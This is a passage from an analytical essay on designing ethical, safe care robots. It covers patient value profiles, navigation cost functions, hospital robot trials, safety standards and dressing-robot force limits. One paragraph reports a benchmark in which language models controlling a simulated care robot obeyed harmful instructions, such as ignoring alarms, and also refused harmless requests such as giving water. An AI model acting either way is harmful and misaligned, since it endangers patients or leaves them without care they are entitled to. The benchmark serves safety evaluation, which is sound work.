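GenEth applies the same principle to every patient. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, want the trade-offs to differ between patients and to change while the robot is operating. They criticise van Wynsberghe's care-centred method for leaving trade-offs to designers, who cannot adjust to each patient during care as a good carer does.

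The "attentive framework" distinguishes two types of value. Intrinsic values are the goals of a care practice, and designers fix them. Extrinsic values describe how a patient wants to be treated during that care. In a bath, hygiene, safety and privacy are intrinsic, while independence, social connectedness and quietness are extrinsic. The robot keeps a ranked list of extrinsic values for each patient and considers the highest ones first when it chooses an action. It updates the list by asking the patient or a guardian, listening to what they tell it, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation. It cannot change some settings, such as the speed of its arm.

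In one scenario, a patient has woken late for her medicine and is getting out of bed half dressed. The robot outside her door does not know this. If she ranks privacy first, the robot knocks. If she ranks independence first, it knocks again instead of calling a human caregiver. If she ranks social connectedness first and privacy and dignity near the bottom, it lets itself in.

The last choice shows that a single ranking of values can be too crude. A woman who enjoys unexpected visits has not agreed to be seen half dressed, and she might rank privacy first at that moment and company first an hour later. Whether a value is fixed or adjustable also depends on the situation, since privacy is a fixed goal while she is bathing but adjustable when a visitor is at her bedroom door.

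Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea with scenarios rather than a working robot. A nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist commented on the scenarios, and then 102 people started an online survey. Only 50 finished it, including 12 aged 50 to 79. Of those 50, 45 thought the robot had treated them as they wanted when it knocked out of respect for privacy, compared with 38 when it walked in.

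The experts were more critical, above all of persuasion. One design had the robot bring medicine to the patient's mouth. The ethicist suggested that the robot stand in front of the television instead, but the nurse ruled out threats, intimidation, misdirection and lying. The robotics academic warned that someone else may already have given the patient the dose. The same could be true of the refused tablet. If a nurse has just given the resident his seizure medicine, refusing the tablet protects him from a second dose, and every score for harm is wrong.

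Poulsen and Burmeister think the robot needs "computational consciousness", a software model of human awareness, to understand each situation. They concede that patients probably couldn't examine or change how such a robot makes ethical decisions. In their own survey, however, 82% of respondents wanted to be able to change how the robot decides, and 66% would need to understand its decisions before trusting it. A plain ranked list that patients can read would serve them better, and the robot wouldn't need computational consciousness to sort it.

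### Giving or choosing a value profile

A value profile is a ready-made ranking of values. A robot could come with several, and a person in the early stages of dementia could choose one. She could watch the robot knock and wait, then watch it knock and come in, and pick the behaviour she likes. This would be better than asking her to rank "dignity" against "social connectedness". Staff could record her reasons for later, when she may no longer be able to choose.

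At that stage a proxy has to give her a profile or revise the old one. Poulsen and Burmeister cite research showing that personality and values can change as dementia progresses, so the profile needs updating. Their computer scientist warned that a robot that kept checking its interpretation with the patient could become "insufferable". Staff could instead review the profile every few weeks and whenever she repeatedly refuses something.

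A care setting can also have its own profile. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated an elder-care robot with a moral "character", inspired by virtue ethics, that people can tune to the ethical demands of its setting. A rehabilitation unit might give independence a high priority by default, while a dementia ward might prioritise calm. These defaults save time on admission, but a resident who cannot ask for a change may keep the ward's profile for years. If a resident lacks capacity, the default should therefore expire unless someone who knows them confirms it.

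### Language models as choosers

Duty scores and value lists both require people to specify actions and values in advance. A large language model can use a description of a room to propose an action in a situation that nobody listed, but that action may be harmful.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models control of a robot in a simulated room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or refusing water to a patient because he speaks a foreign language. Another model judged the responses against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. On average, the models violated these principles 54.4% of the time, with a range from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models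 and 72.8% for models with openly available weights. Newer models tended to do better. Extra training on medical material did not significantly improve results overall.

Some models also refused harmless requests, which could leave a patient without basic help such as a drink of water. The average rate was 11.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6, from one of the safest families, refused 33.5%. A prompt reminding models to behave responsibly raised one small medical model's refusals from 7% to 96.3%.

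Refusing to push a patient out of bed requires no weighing of values, so this test reveals little about trade-offs. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines them more directly. Ng and Kasneci asked four models whom a robot should help first and collected 57,600 decisions. In the care scenarios, the robot had to choose between three residents and one in dementia therapy, between a distressed child and a grandparent, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient in rehabilitation. They varied the country, language and prompt, and repeated each question 100 times.

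The models often gave the same answer in every run of a scenario, but their priorities changed between scenarios. GPT-4o favoured the homeless patient in all 100 runs for 9 of the 16 combinations of country and prompt. When choosing whether to rebook a celebrity's ticket or an ordinary traveller's, it favoured the celebrity in all 100 runs for 14 of the 16. In Chinese, the models mostly favoured the child over the grandparent at home, but the older person over the younger one for a welfare appointment. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that context may justify such differences. The contrast between the homeless patient and the celebrity is harder to defend, because status should not give anyone priority in either setting.

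Telling the models to reason step by step sometimes made them less responsive to differences between countries, while giving them examples of local attitudes helped most consistently. All four models are several generations old. The human opinions used for comparison come from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, so they are weak evidence of what residents think about therapy sessions.

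*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 newer models with 25 American physicians on 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options. The researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or was neutral towards (0) each of four values, which were autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice. They subtracted one option's labels from the other's, much as GenEth does, but then estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to each value.

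Most models had priorities within the range found among the physicians, but they were much more consistent on individual cases than the physicians were as a group. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The model's answers did not vary more where the physicians were more divided. A patient who doubts one doctor's advice can ask another and may hear something different. If every robot in a hospital chain ran on the same model, she would get the same answer from all of them.

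Chandak and colleagues compared models with physicians' answers, Ng and Kasneci with the general public's views on cars, and Nakao and Takemoto with a professional code. None compared them with patients or nurses, so these studies cannot establish whether a model would weigh a patient's refusal of a bath as that patient does, or as a nurse who knows her would.

### Whether values share a scale

In the Andersons' tables, +1 for benefit looks like the same amount as +1 for autonomy. Their principle never adds the two, so it doesn't require them to be equal. But its thresholds still set how much benefit outweighs a loss of autonomy. A difference of 3 in benefit outweighs any such loss, while a difference of 2 does not.

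Ranking the values removes the need to measure them, but the highest-ranked value may then determine the action even when little of it is at stake. For example, a robot that always put social connectedness first would wake a resident to chat. To avoid this, the robot has to weigh how much each value gains or loses, which again requires a scale.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a resident can't rank a bath with a talkative carer against a quiet one with a robot. If the two were equally good, slightly warmer water would make the robot's bath better. But she may still be unable to rank them, which suggests that they were never equal. If each bath is given a total score, one score must be higher or the two must be equal, and either result misrepresents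 her view.

A designer can accept Raz's argument and still use scores, because most choices on a ward are not the kind he describes. For example, failing to report a dangerous missed dose is worse than annoying someone. Scores are least trustworthy when they are close, so that is a good reason for the robot to ask the patient instead of acting on a one-point difference.

### Who sets the numbers

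Experts don't always agree on the scores. Eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues, and pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels on average. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all, and seldom about whether it helped or harmed that value. One score in the Andersons' table is also puzzling, because reminding a patient to take medicine gets −1 for doing good to the patient. There may be a sound reason for this, but a nurse could not work it out from the number.

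Draper and Sorell (2014) concluded that the six values of the ACCOMPANY project needed putting into operation more than they needed revising. Their focus groups offer a partial check on the Andersons' principle. Participants made an exception to autonomy for serious harm, which fits the principle's condition about harm. They gave no such support to the condition about benefit, under which the robot reports a competent adult for missing out on something very good for her. An ethicist may find that reasonable because the report forces nothing on the woman, but she may still feel that the robot has told on her.

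The right score also depends on who receives the report. Nurses on an acute ward record refused doses anyway, so notifying them takes little autonomy from the patient. At home, the same message might go to a daughter who is looking for a reason to move her mother into care. Experts can agree on the duties and the thresholds, but the patient or someone who knows her well has to score how much an alert would reduce her autonomy.

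### Fixed limits

Poulsen and Burmeister guard against bad rankings by making intrinsic values impossible to adjust. They sensibly want more than one such value, because a robot whose only measure of good care was avoiding harm might confine patients to their beds. However, their examples of intrinsic values include both safety and freedom, which conflict when a resident who often falls wants to walk. Fixing both values doesn't settle which one the robot should put first.

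Limits on actions work better than limits on values. Designers can forbid a robot to put a tablet into anyone's mouth, or require it to report every missed dose of a particular drug. Each limit is still a trade-off, but people make it in advance and can explain and revise it. A rule to report every missed heart tablet protects most residents, but it would pester a dying woman who has agreed with her doctor to stop taking them, unless someone removes the tablets from the robot's list. Limits matter even more for a robot that runs on a language model. Given the violation rates Nakao and Takemoto found, guardrails like ALMI's should block forbidden actions no matter how the model ranks them.

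The Andersons would keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists disagree. Whether to try again to persuade a patient who has refused is probably one of these. The robot still has to do something, though, and its default action will settle the question for the time being. On an acute ward, handing the decision to a nurse is a sensible default because one is usually nearby. In a private home at night there may be nobody to hand it to, so the patient and her carers need to agree beforehand on what the robot will do.

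## How a robot moves among people in hospitals and care homes

A robot's software chooses where to go next many times a second, so the robot can't call a nurse whenever someone walks towards it in a corridor. Any of these choices may hold somebody up. Planning software often relies on a cost function, a formula that scores possible movements so that the robot can pick the one with the lowest score. A value such as responsiveness affects the route only if someone has built it into the formula or into the limits on which movements are allowed.

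*From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, the Delft thesis that turned care-centred value-sensitive design into tools for engineers, describes how three values are translated into code for a TIAGo, the same make of robot used for ALMI. This TIAGo works as a porter, carrying medical goods or waste between wards. Nicolas Landuyt wrote the thesis during an internship at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch company with a background in nuclear technology and remotely operated machines.

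### The same words, different meanings

Landuyt's thesis reports interviews with 19 people before the programming began. He interviewed the company's four engineers for 45 to 60 minutes each. For the rest, he sat in on structured interviews run by a partner project in a care facility, and asked nurses and movement therapists his own questions while the robot was there. The engineers and the people interviewed at the care facility used the same words for values but meant different things by them.

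| Value | What care staff meant | What engineers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body and mood | Detecting an obstacle or a change in a sensor |
| Responsibility | Taking work off the staff | Being liable if something goes wrong |
| Competence | Patients trust the robot and walk along with it | The robot completes its task |
| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | A light or click confirms a command |
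| Reciprocity | The chat over coffee is part of the care | A pleasant extra |
| Justice | Older people who don't understand the technology are not left out | One general solution serves everyone |

A nurse who asked this company for a "responsible" robot might have received one that keeps good records for the insurer. The table is based on short quotations sorted by one person, and Landuyt does not claim that it applies to nurses and engineers in general.

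The engineers cared about patients. One said the ultimate goal was to see whether the robot helps, but that a patient's experience is harder to measure than how many kilograms a robot can lift, and so harder to consider during development. The project lead admitted that the team left checking patients' experience until the last moment because it had no structure for doing so earlier. Landuyt partly blames van Wynsberghe's method, which goes from describing a robot to evaluating it, with no step for the months of programming in between.

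### Three values as ways of moving

Landuyt selected three of the six values that had come up often and caused the sharpest disagreements, and used a value hierarchy to derive a design requirement from each of the three.

Responsiveness became "legibility", meaning that people can tell from the robot's movement where it is about to go. The TIAGo's base can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives bystanders no warning. The software therefore allows it only to drive forwards and turn, so that its body points where it is going.

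Attentiveness became a requirement that the robot treat people differently from objects. Its route planner must distinguish a person from a parked trolley and adjust how it scores possible routes as the robot gets closer to the person.

The value of justice became a requirement that the robot's settings be adjustable. Landuyt wanted the robot to suit places with different needs, such as a fast-paced hospital and a slower care home, whereas the engineers tended to equate fairness with treating every site alike.

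The first translation keeps part of the original value, since a robot that turns early lets a patient see that it has taken account of her. But the care staff had talked about patients feeling heard, and a robot can signal its route perfectly while ignoring a resident who says good morning. The second loses more, because a penalty based on distance is the same for a visitor looking at his phone and a patient about to faint, and attentiveness, to the nurses, meant noticing the difference. The third leaves out their worry altogether, because a care home setting does not help a resident who doesn't understand what the machine is.

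Even the reduced form of attentiveness was hard to test. The robot's laser scanner could not detect the simulator's human figures, so Landuyt wrote a program that passed their exact positions to the planner. A real TIAGo would have to detect people itself, and its navigation laser scans only a flat plane about 20 cm above the floor, at the height of a patient's shins. By default, the planner tracks only two people.

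### A planner that shows which side it will pass on

Robots like this usually use Nav2, a free navigation package that many companies build on. It avoids collisions and finds efficient routes, but when a person blocks the way, the robot may freeze or turn on the spot, and the two can end up waiting for each other.

Landuyt replaced it with Social Momentum, a method that Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues had developed. Two people who pass in a corridor briefly rotate around a point between them, anticlockwise if both keep right and clockwise if both keep left. A walker who commits to one direction early shows the other which side to take, which avoids the awkward doorway shuffle that happens when neither commits.

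Every 0.05 seconds, the software generates 250 possible paths for the next three seconds and gives each a cost:

J = w₁ × goal + w₂ × obstacles + w₃ × momentum

The goal term is lower for paths that bring the robot closer to its destination, and the obstacle term is higher for paths that come too close to an obstacle. The momentum term lowers the cost of a path that keeps the same direction of rotation throughout and raises the cost of one that switches. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts.

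To illustrate the momentum term, suppose a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second approaches a woman walking at 1 metre per second, and each keeps 30 cm to the right of the line midway between them. The term multiplies each one's distance from that line by their speed and adds the results, giving 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.42. The sign is positive because they are rotating anticlockwise around each other. If the robot cuts across to the woman's other side, the rotation reverses and the sign becomes negative. The software detects the switch by comparing the signs at neighbouring moments along the path.

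### What the weights measure

Landuyt found the weights written as fixed numbers in the code he inherited. Progress towards the goal has a weight of 2.0. Keeping to the same side earns a reward of 11.0 multiplied by the size of the momentum, and switching sides brings a fixed penalty of 10.0. Landuyt divides 11 by 2 and concludes that the robot gives politeness 5.5 times as much weight as efficiency.

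The ratio between the weights on momentum and progress doesn't show how much more one matters than the other, because the two terms are not on the same scale. Momentum here is a distance multiplied by a speed, while progress is presumably a distance. In the same way, a price of 11 per gram is not 5.5 times a price of 2 per kilogram. How much each term contributes depends on what is happening in the corridor.

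Suppose the goal term is the distance left at the end of a path, in metres. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot can get 1.2 metres closer in three seconds, which is worth 2.4 points. In the example above, keeping to one side earns 11 × 0.42 points at each of about 14 comparisons along the path, or about 65 points. If the robot and the woman are each only 1 cm from the midline, keeping to one side earns about 2.2 points. With the same weights, politeness therefore counts 27 times as much as efficiency in the first encounter and slightly less than efficiency in the second.

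The effect of the fixed 10-point penalty for switching sides also depends on how the code scores distance. Three seconds at full speed count for only 2.4 points, so this robot would hardly ever switch sides to save time. If the code instead added up the remaining distance at all 15 steps of the path, those three seconds would count for about 19 points, which could outweigh the penalty.

The name "politeness" overstates how considerate the momentum term makes the robot. The reward grows with distance from the midline, which gives the woman more room, but it also grows with speed, so at the same distance a robot gets a higher reward for hurrying past her than for passing slowly.

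More importantly, these numbers could only be changed by editing the source code, so no nurse could adjust them, and an engineer who reused the program might never learn that someone had already set the trade-off. Landuyt proposes a slider between urgency and comfort that care staff could move while the robot is running. Staff would need to see the robot drive past someone at several slider positions, because they could learn little about its behaviour from the label "comfort" or the number 11.

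### Speed, personal space and smoothness

Some limits apply regardless of the cost function. Landuyt capped the robot's speed at 0.4 metres per second. In the simulation, the hurrying nurse walked at 1.43 metres per second or more, and even the frail patient could walk at up to 0.7.

To compare the two planners, the thesis defines measures of comfort. It represents personal space as an ellipse around each person, reaching 0.6 metres to the front and back but 0.3 metres to each side, because people need more room in the direction they are walking. It also counts any approach within 0.45 metres as an intrusion, a threshold taken from the anthropologist Edward Hall's work on how close people stand to each other.

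The thesis measures smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A passenger feels jerk when a bus driver stamps on the brake. The thesis treats an average below 5 metres per second cubed as comfortable. Giving way makes the robot travel farther, which is measured by dividing the length of its path by the straight-line distance from start to finish.

| Measure | Nav2 | Social Momentum |
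|---|---|---|
| Average jerk in ordinary traffic (m/s³) | About 12 to 14 | About 3 to 4 |
| Path length divided by straight line, narrow passage | About 1.2 | About 1.5 |
| Closest approach to a person | Usually kept further away in the busy hallway | Often came within 0.45 m |

Over a straight-line distance of 10 metres, Nav2 would travel about 12 metres and Social Momentum about 15. Some of Social Momentum's extra distance is unrelated to its social behaviour, because Nav2 had a map of the whole building, while Social Momentum planned only its next few seconds and had trouble with walls.

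The last row is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because the planner designed to be considerate moved the robot smoothly but intruded on people's personal space. A patient who is unsteady on her feet might prefer a robot that moves jerkily a metre away to one that moves smoothly right beside her. Neither smoothness nor distance measures how hard the robot would hit her in a collision.

The thesis also measures politeness. A robot counts as polite if its speed falls by more than 0.1 metres per second for each metre it moves closer to a person. Social Momentum slowed down steadily, but in narrow hallways this often set off a warning of a collision within two seconds, and the robot froze in front of the person it was supposed to make way for.

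### What people in hospitals and care homes chose

Landuyt then showed videos of both planners to 20 people, including care workers, managers, support staff, engineers and a doctor. The videos covered three situations: a busy hallway, a narrow passage with a wheelchair user, and a nurse rushing to an emergency. The interview script included questions about how participants' bodies would react to the robot, what its attitude would be if it were a colleague, and which planner they would install permanently.

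According to the thesis, hospital participants strongly preferred Nav2 in the first two situations because it kept to its lane and they could predict it, even though it moved less smoothly. Some found Social Momentum's yielding erratic. Care home participants reportedly preferred Social Momentum because they saw its detours as attentive to residents and Nav2's stopping and waiting as unresponsive. In the emergency, both groups preferred Social Momentum.

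The appendix lists individual choices for 16 of the 20 participants, and those choices support only part of this account. The table shows how many participants chose Social Momentum.

| Situation | Care home (7 people) | Hospital (6 people) | Clinic or disability care (3 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow passage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Hospital participants preferred Nav2 in ordinary traffic, and so did most care home participants, by four to three in the hallway and six to one in the narrow passage. Even if the four missing people all worked in care homes and chose Social Momentum, it would have had only 5 of the 11 care home votes in the narrow passage. The hallway result may indicate a difference between the settings, but the groups are so small that two changed votes would remove it.

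The traffic situation affected people's choices much more than the institution did. Across all settings, 12 of the 16 chose Nav2 in the hallway and 14 chose it in the narrow passage, while 14 chose Social Momentum in the emergency. People apparently wanted a robot that keeps to its path in ordinary traffic and gets out of the way when a nurse is running. Their reasons may have varied between settings, as the thesis reports, but the counts don't show a preference for yielding in care homes.

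This weakens the thesis's main recommendation, which is to give robots different settings in hospitals and care homes. In a hospital, the robot would keep its course at an average of more than 0.8 metres per second, twice the study's cap on Social Momentum, and rely on people to adapt. In a care home, it would slow down, stop or move aside, on the assumption that residents cannot adapt. One passage of the thesis recommends leaving a small margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, but a later passage recommends the opposite. Giving residents more room is still sensible because they are frail, but this vote is not evidence for it.

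Two of the six hospital participants were robotics engineers, and only one person in the table was a patient. The human figures in the simulation followed fixed paths and would have walked into the robot. In a real corridor, the robot signals which side it is taking so that people can move to the other. The study therefore tested how the signal looks on a screen, but could not test whether anyone would respond to it.

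### Robots on working wards

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, observed an autonomous delivery robot at one hospital and found dramatic differences between the medical and post-partum units. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and traffic and clutter in the corridors got in the robot's way. Staff on the post-partum units, where mothers recover after giving birth, made the robot part of their routine.

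Pauline Boinot's summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the robot's warmer reception on the post-natal unit to the work there. Critical situations were rarer, and staff had less need to multitask. A maintenance worker who did not also have to transport patients was always there to load the linen. The team came to regard the robot as a useful colleague.

Both kinds of unit had the same robot, and classifying the setting only as "hospital" would have missed the difference between them. This is better evidence that the setting matters than the thesis offers, because it comes from people who had to work around the robot. It also suggests that the relevant setting is smaller than a building. Planning smoother movements might have helped on the medical units, but they would still have had no one free to unload the linen.

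The Finnish trial of Välkky tested a different kind of robot, a humanoid on a moving base that a nurse operates from another room. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (*Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, 2024) followed the robot in 2023 on a working neurological ward for people recovering from strokes. The nurse wore a virtual-reality headset, drove the robot with joysticks and turned its head by turning her own. The researchers held three focus groups with nurses as training began, and three months later interviewed six nurse operators, two managers and one patient. Five other patients had agreed to an interview but could not take part because they became too ill, went home or had medical procedures.

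The nurses were enthusiastic about Välkky at first but soon found that it could do little on the ward. One called it "kind of disappointing" that she could not be helpful with the robot. The hospital had not provided a dedicated network, although the head of nursing had asked about it repeatedly. When the signal dropped, Välkky slowed down or stopped until the trainers restarted it. The problem was worst in the afternoons because other activity on the wards was using the network. Moving considerately around people therefore depends on a reliable connection as well as a suitable cost function, since a robot that stalls can block a doorway.

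Having a human operator did not guarantee attentiveness to the patient either. A nurse explained that operators have to concentrate on the camera view and the robot's surroundings, which distracts them from what is happening to the patient. Van Wynsberghe made the same complaint about the remote control of a mechanical lift. Most operators also felt sick in the headset until the engineers adjusted it. One could not tell where sounds on the ward were coming from because she kept hearing the motors in the robot's head.

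Patients read meaning into movements that had none. When Välkky raised its arms, they said it was angry. Landuyt had removed sideways movement from the TIAGo because people could not predict it, but patients and staff on the ward in Finland found Välkky's sideways movement charming and laughed at its "dance". The same movement may amuse someone watching from bed and alarm someone who has to get past the robot in a corridor.

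People's reactions to the robot also depended on who was with it. According to one nurse, patients responded well when a nurse accompanied Välkky, and even some of the more disoriented remembered it and patted it on the shoulder. When it came with a roboticist who wore no uniform, a patient asked where the nurse was. Nettleton and colleagues also saw hesitant patients relax at a second or third meeting and begin to chat to the robot or tease it. On this ward, a familiar face and earlier meetings seem to have mattered at least as much as the way the robot moved, and a planner cannot supply either. The evidence is thin, since a commercial company led the trial and the researchers interviewed only one patient.

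Repeated meetings between patients and robots are hard to arrange when there are few robots. ChristianaCare's *charting nurse led innovation* describes a three-year American pilot, launched in 2022, that sent three robots to more than 80 inpatient units to do repetitive, nonclinical tasks for nurses. If the robots divided their time evenly, each would serve about 27 units, and many patients would go home before meeting a robot twice.

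## Physical safety and acceptable risk on different wards

Robots that dress, lift or steady patients have to press on their bodies, so engineers can't make them safe by keeping them half a metre away from people. They have to decide how hard a robot may press, how fast it may move and when it must stop. They start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a machine could hurt somebody.

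### From hazards to limits

Guide words make a search for hazards more thorough, because a team that only imagines what could go wrong tends to list the accidents it already had in mind. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier analysis of a dressing robot that used the words omission, commission, early, late and value. For the action of pulling up a sleeve, "omission" would mean that the robot doesn't pull and leaves the patient half dressed, and "commission" that it pulls when nobody asked. "Early" would mean that it pulls before the patient's hand is in the cuff, "late" that it stops only after the cloth has caught, and "value" that it pulls with the wrong strength.

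The team then estimates how badly each hazard could injure someone and how often it is likely to occur. Some teams score both and multiply the scores. Suppose a bump that leaves a bruise scores 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood, while a fall that breaks a hip scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood. Both products are 5, although few patients would think the two equally bad, so severe injuries need separate attention. The scores also hold only for a particular group of patients, because a nudge that a visitor barely notices can knock over someone who has just had a hip operation.

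The most reliable protection is built into the machine. A short arm cannot reach a patient's throat, and a weak motor cannot crush a finger even if the software fails. Force limits, speed limits and emergency stops come next, and warnings come last because a confused patient may not follow them. Speed matters because a moving robot's energy rises with the square of its speed. A 70 kg robot has 5.6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.4 metres per second and 22.4 joules at 0.8. Landuyt's thesis recommended roughly 0.8 metres per second for hospitals. Testers press the robot against force sensors, overload it and disconnect parts of it to check that the limits hold.

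### What the standard and the law cover

The main international standard for "personal care robots" is ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014). It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people, including robots that touch their users, but not medical devices. When it came out, there were no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard a collision must be to cause pain or injury, so engineers could not look up a safe force.

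In June 2026 the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still current, and ISO listed its replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar notice from a testing company, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that does not confirm publication. The new edition extends to commercial service robots but still excludes medical uses. According to CEN's *Robotics* (2024), the 2024 draft set no requirements for transporting people, so a hospital that wants a robot to carry patients may have to find those requirements in another standard. The industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots.

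Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, raises a more basic objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety depends on how the person and the robot react to each other, and that the revision has no binding criteria or test methods for the resulting hazards. He also asks whose gait sets the baseline, since the working groups do not systematically include older adults. A robot tested with people who step aside promptly could pass the test and still hit someone with Parkinson's disease whose feet freeze.

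Standards are usually voluntary. The law that applies depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the robot to do.

| Law | Care robots it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Robots intended to treat or monitor illness, or to compensate for a disability | Has applied since May 2021, with longer deadlines for some older devices |
| EU machinery law | Robots as powered machines | Directive 2006/42/EC applies until Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027 |
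| EU AI Act | Robots whose AI has a safety function in a regulated product, such as many medical devices | The main duties for these products start on 2 August 2028 |
| US medical device law | Robots intended to diagnose or treat, or to affect how the body works | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them by level of risk; its new quality rules took effect on 2 February 2026 |
| US consumer and workplace law | Other robots in homes and hospitals | No general approval before sale; UL 3300 is a voluntary safety standard |

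An amendment has delayed the AI Act date, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The United States has no general federal counterpart to the Act.

The rules that apply to a dressing robot depend heavily on its stated purpose. If a company sells it to compensate for disability after a stroke, it is probably a medical device in the EU and needs clinical evidence. If the company sells the same robot as a convenience for anyone, complying with machinery law may be enough, even though the robot pulls the sleeve with the same force.

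### Pulling a sleeve over a stiff arm

In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) first measured the force a person uses to dress someone, to find out how hard a robot should pull. An occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the left arms of seven healthy people, using a hand-held device that recorded force. Each of the seven imitated four patterns of spasticity, the involuntary muscle tightness that can bend an arm after a stroke, for a total of 28 trials. The researchers also staged disruptions to see how the therapist would adapt.

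The researchers set the robot's force thresholds according to what participants found comfortable. Up to 15 newtons counts as normal, 15 to 35 as a possible snag and anything above 35 as hazardous. Holding up a 1.5 kg bag takes about 15 newtons, and a 3.6 kg bag about 35. Healthy people can imitate the way stroke patients bend their arms, but not fragile skin, a painful shoulder or a loss of feeling. The researchers expect to adjust the thresholds for older people and stroke patients, and the 35-newton limit is provisional until someone does.

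When the force passes 35 newtons, the robot stops and asks through a text chatbot whether the user can help. If she agrees, its arm yields to her touch so she can free the cloth, and it carries on once she confirms. If she can't free it, she can let the robot try or end the task. The robot tries by backing off and changing its path, and gives up after 40 seconds.

In one logged snag, the robot paused about 5 milliseconds after the force crossed the upper threshold and resumed about five seconds later. The force had taken more than seven seconds to climb from 15 to 35 newtons, so the robot could have asked the user for help earlier. But 44 of the 75 snags in the trials with user help never reached the upper threshold, and asking about every snag would exhaust the user.

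Two healthy members of the research group tested the robot while the researchers deliberately trapped the fabric.

| Condition | Trials | Snags above 35 N | Resolved | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user helps | 12 | 31 | 25 | The user ended the task |
| The robot tries alone | 9 | 23 | 20 | The attempt timed out |
| No safeguards | 3 | 61 | 0 | The user pressed the emergency stop in every trial |

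Without safeguards, forces reached 40 to 60 newtons. With safeguards, the robot did about as well alone as with help, so these counts don't support Rafiq and colleagues' view that complex snags need the user's help. A better reason to ask the user is that she should have a say in what happens to her arm.

A user can also report pain. The robot then slows down and asks whether that is enough. If she still wants it gentler at its lowest speed, it stops and calls for assistance. In three trials, the robot stopped twice and finished putting on the sleeve once. Slowing down helps when the pain comes from moving too fast, but a shoulder that hurts at a particular angle will hurt at any speed. The user has to type her replies, and after a stroke she may have only one usable hand and have lost some of her language. The people most likely to need this robot may therefore find it hardest to take control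 from it.

### Hazards as formal requirements

A force threshold is easy to check, but many safety requirements are sentences such as "respond in a timely manner". Chakraborty and colleagues took 146 requirements from the dressing robot's hazard analysis and rewrote them in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that a NASA tool translates into logic. Some sentences contained several duties and had to be split, while others turned out to mean the same thing. The result was 117 distinct requirements, one of which is:

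`Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped`

The hazard is that the robot goes on moving when it no longer knows where the person is. "Upon" refers to the moment when tracking is lost, and "immediately" means that the robot must be still at that same moment. If L stands for lost tracking and S for stopped motion, the logical form is:

G((¬L ∧ X L) → X S) ∧ (L → S)

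G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". The first half requires the robot to have stopped by the next moment if tracking is present now and gone by then. The second half covers a robot that starts up without tracking.

The formula's moments are steps in a calculation, so an engineer still has to establish how long a real arm takes to brake. The formula also requires the robot to be still only at the moment tracking disappears, so on its own it would let the robot move again one step later, still without tracking. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would keep the robot still until tracking returned.

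Even a correct stop can be dangerous. A patient who starts to fall with one arm in a sleeve is still attached to the stopped robot. Two-legged robots need power to balance, so cutting it can make them fall. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO plans a separate standard for two-legged industrial robots by about May 2028.

Formalising the requirements meant replacing vague words with numbers. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds, and detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from an expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments. They would allow a robot to miss up to one possible collision in ten and to leave a problem uncorrected for half a minute. A half-minute delay may be tolerable for a twisted collar, but hardly for a sleeve dragging on a drip. Stating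 the figures formally allows a nurse to see them and object, but does not show that they are right.

Software can check the requirements for contradictions, as it can with SLEEC rules. It found that one requirement made the robot confirm a risky or ambiguous command immediately, while two others made it use several channels, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The researchers proposed a fix but don't report whether it worked. The software also found that the requirements don't specify enough about the robot's condition when it starts up.

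### Falls, lines and wounds on an acute ward

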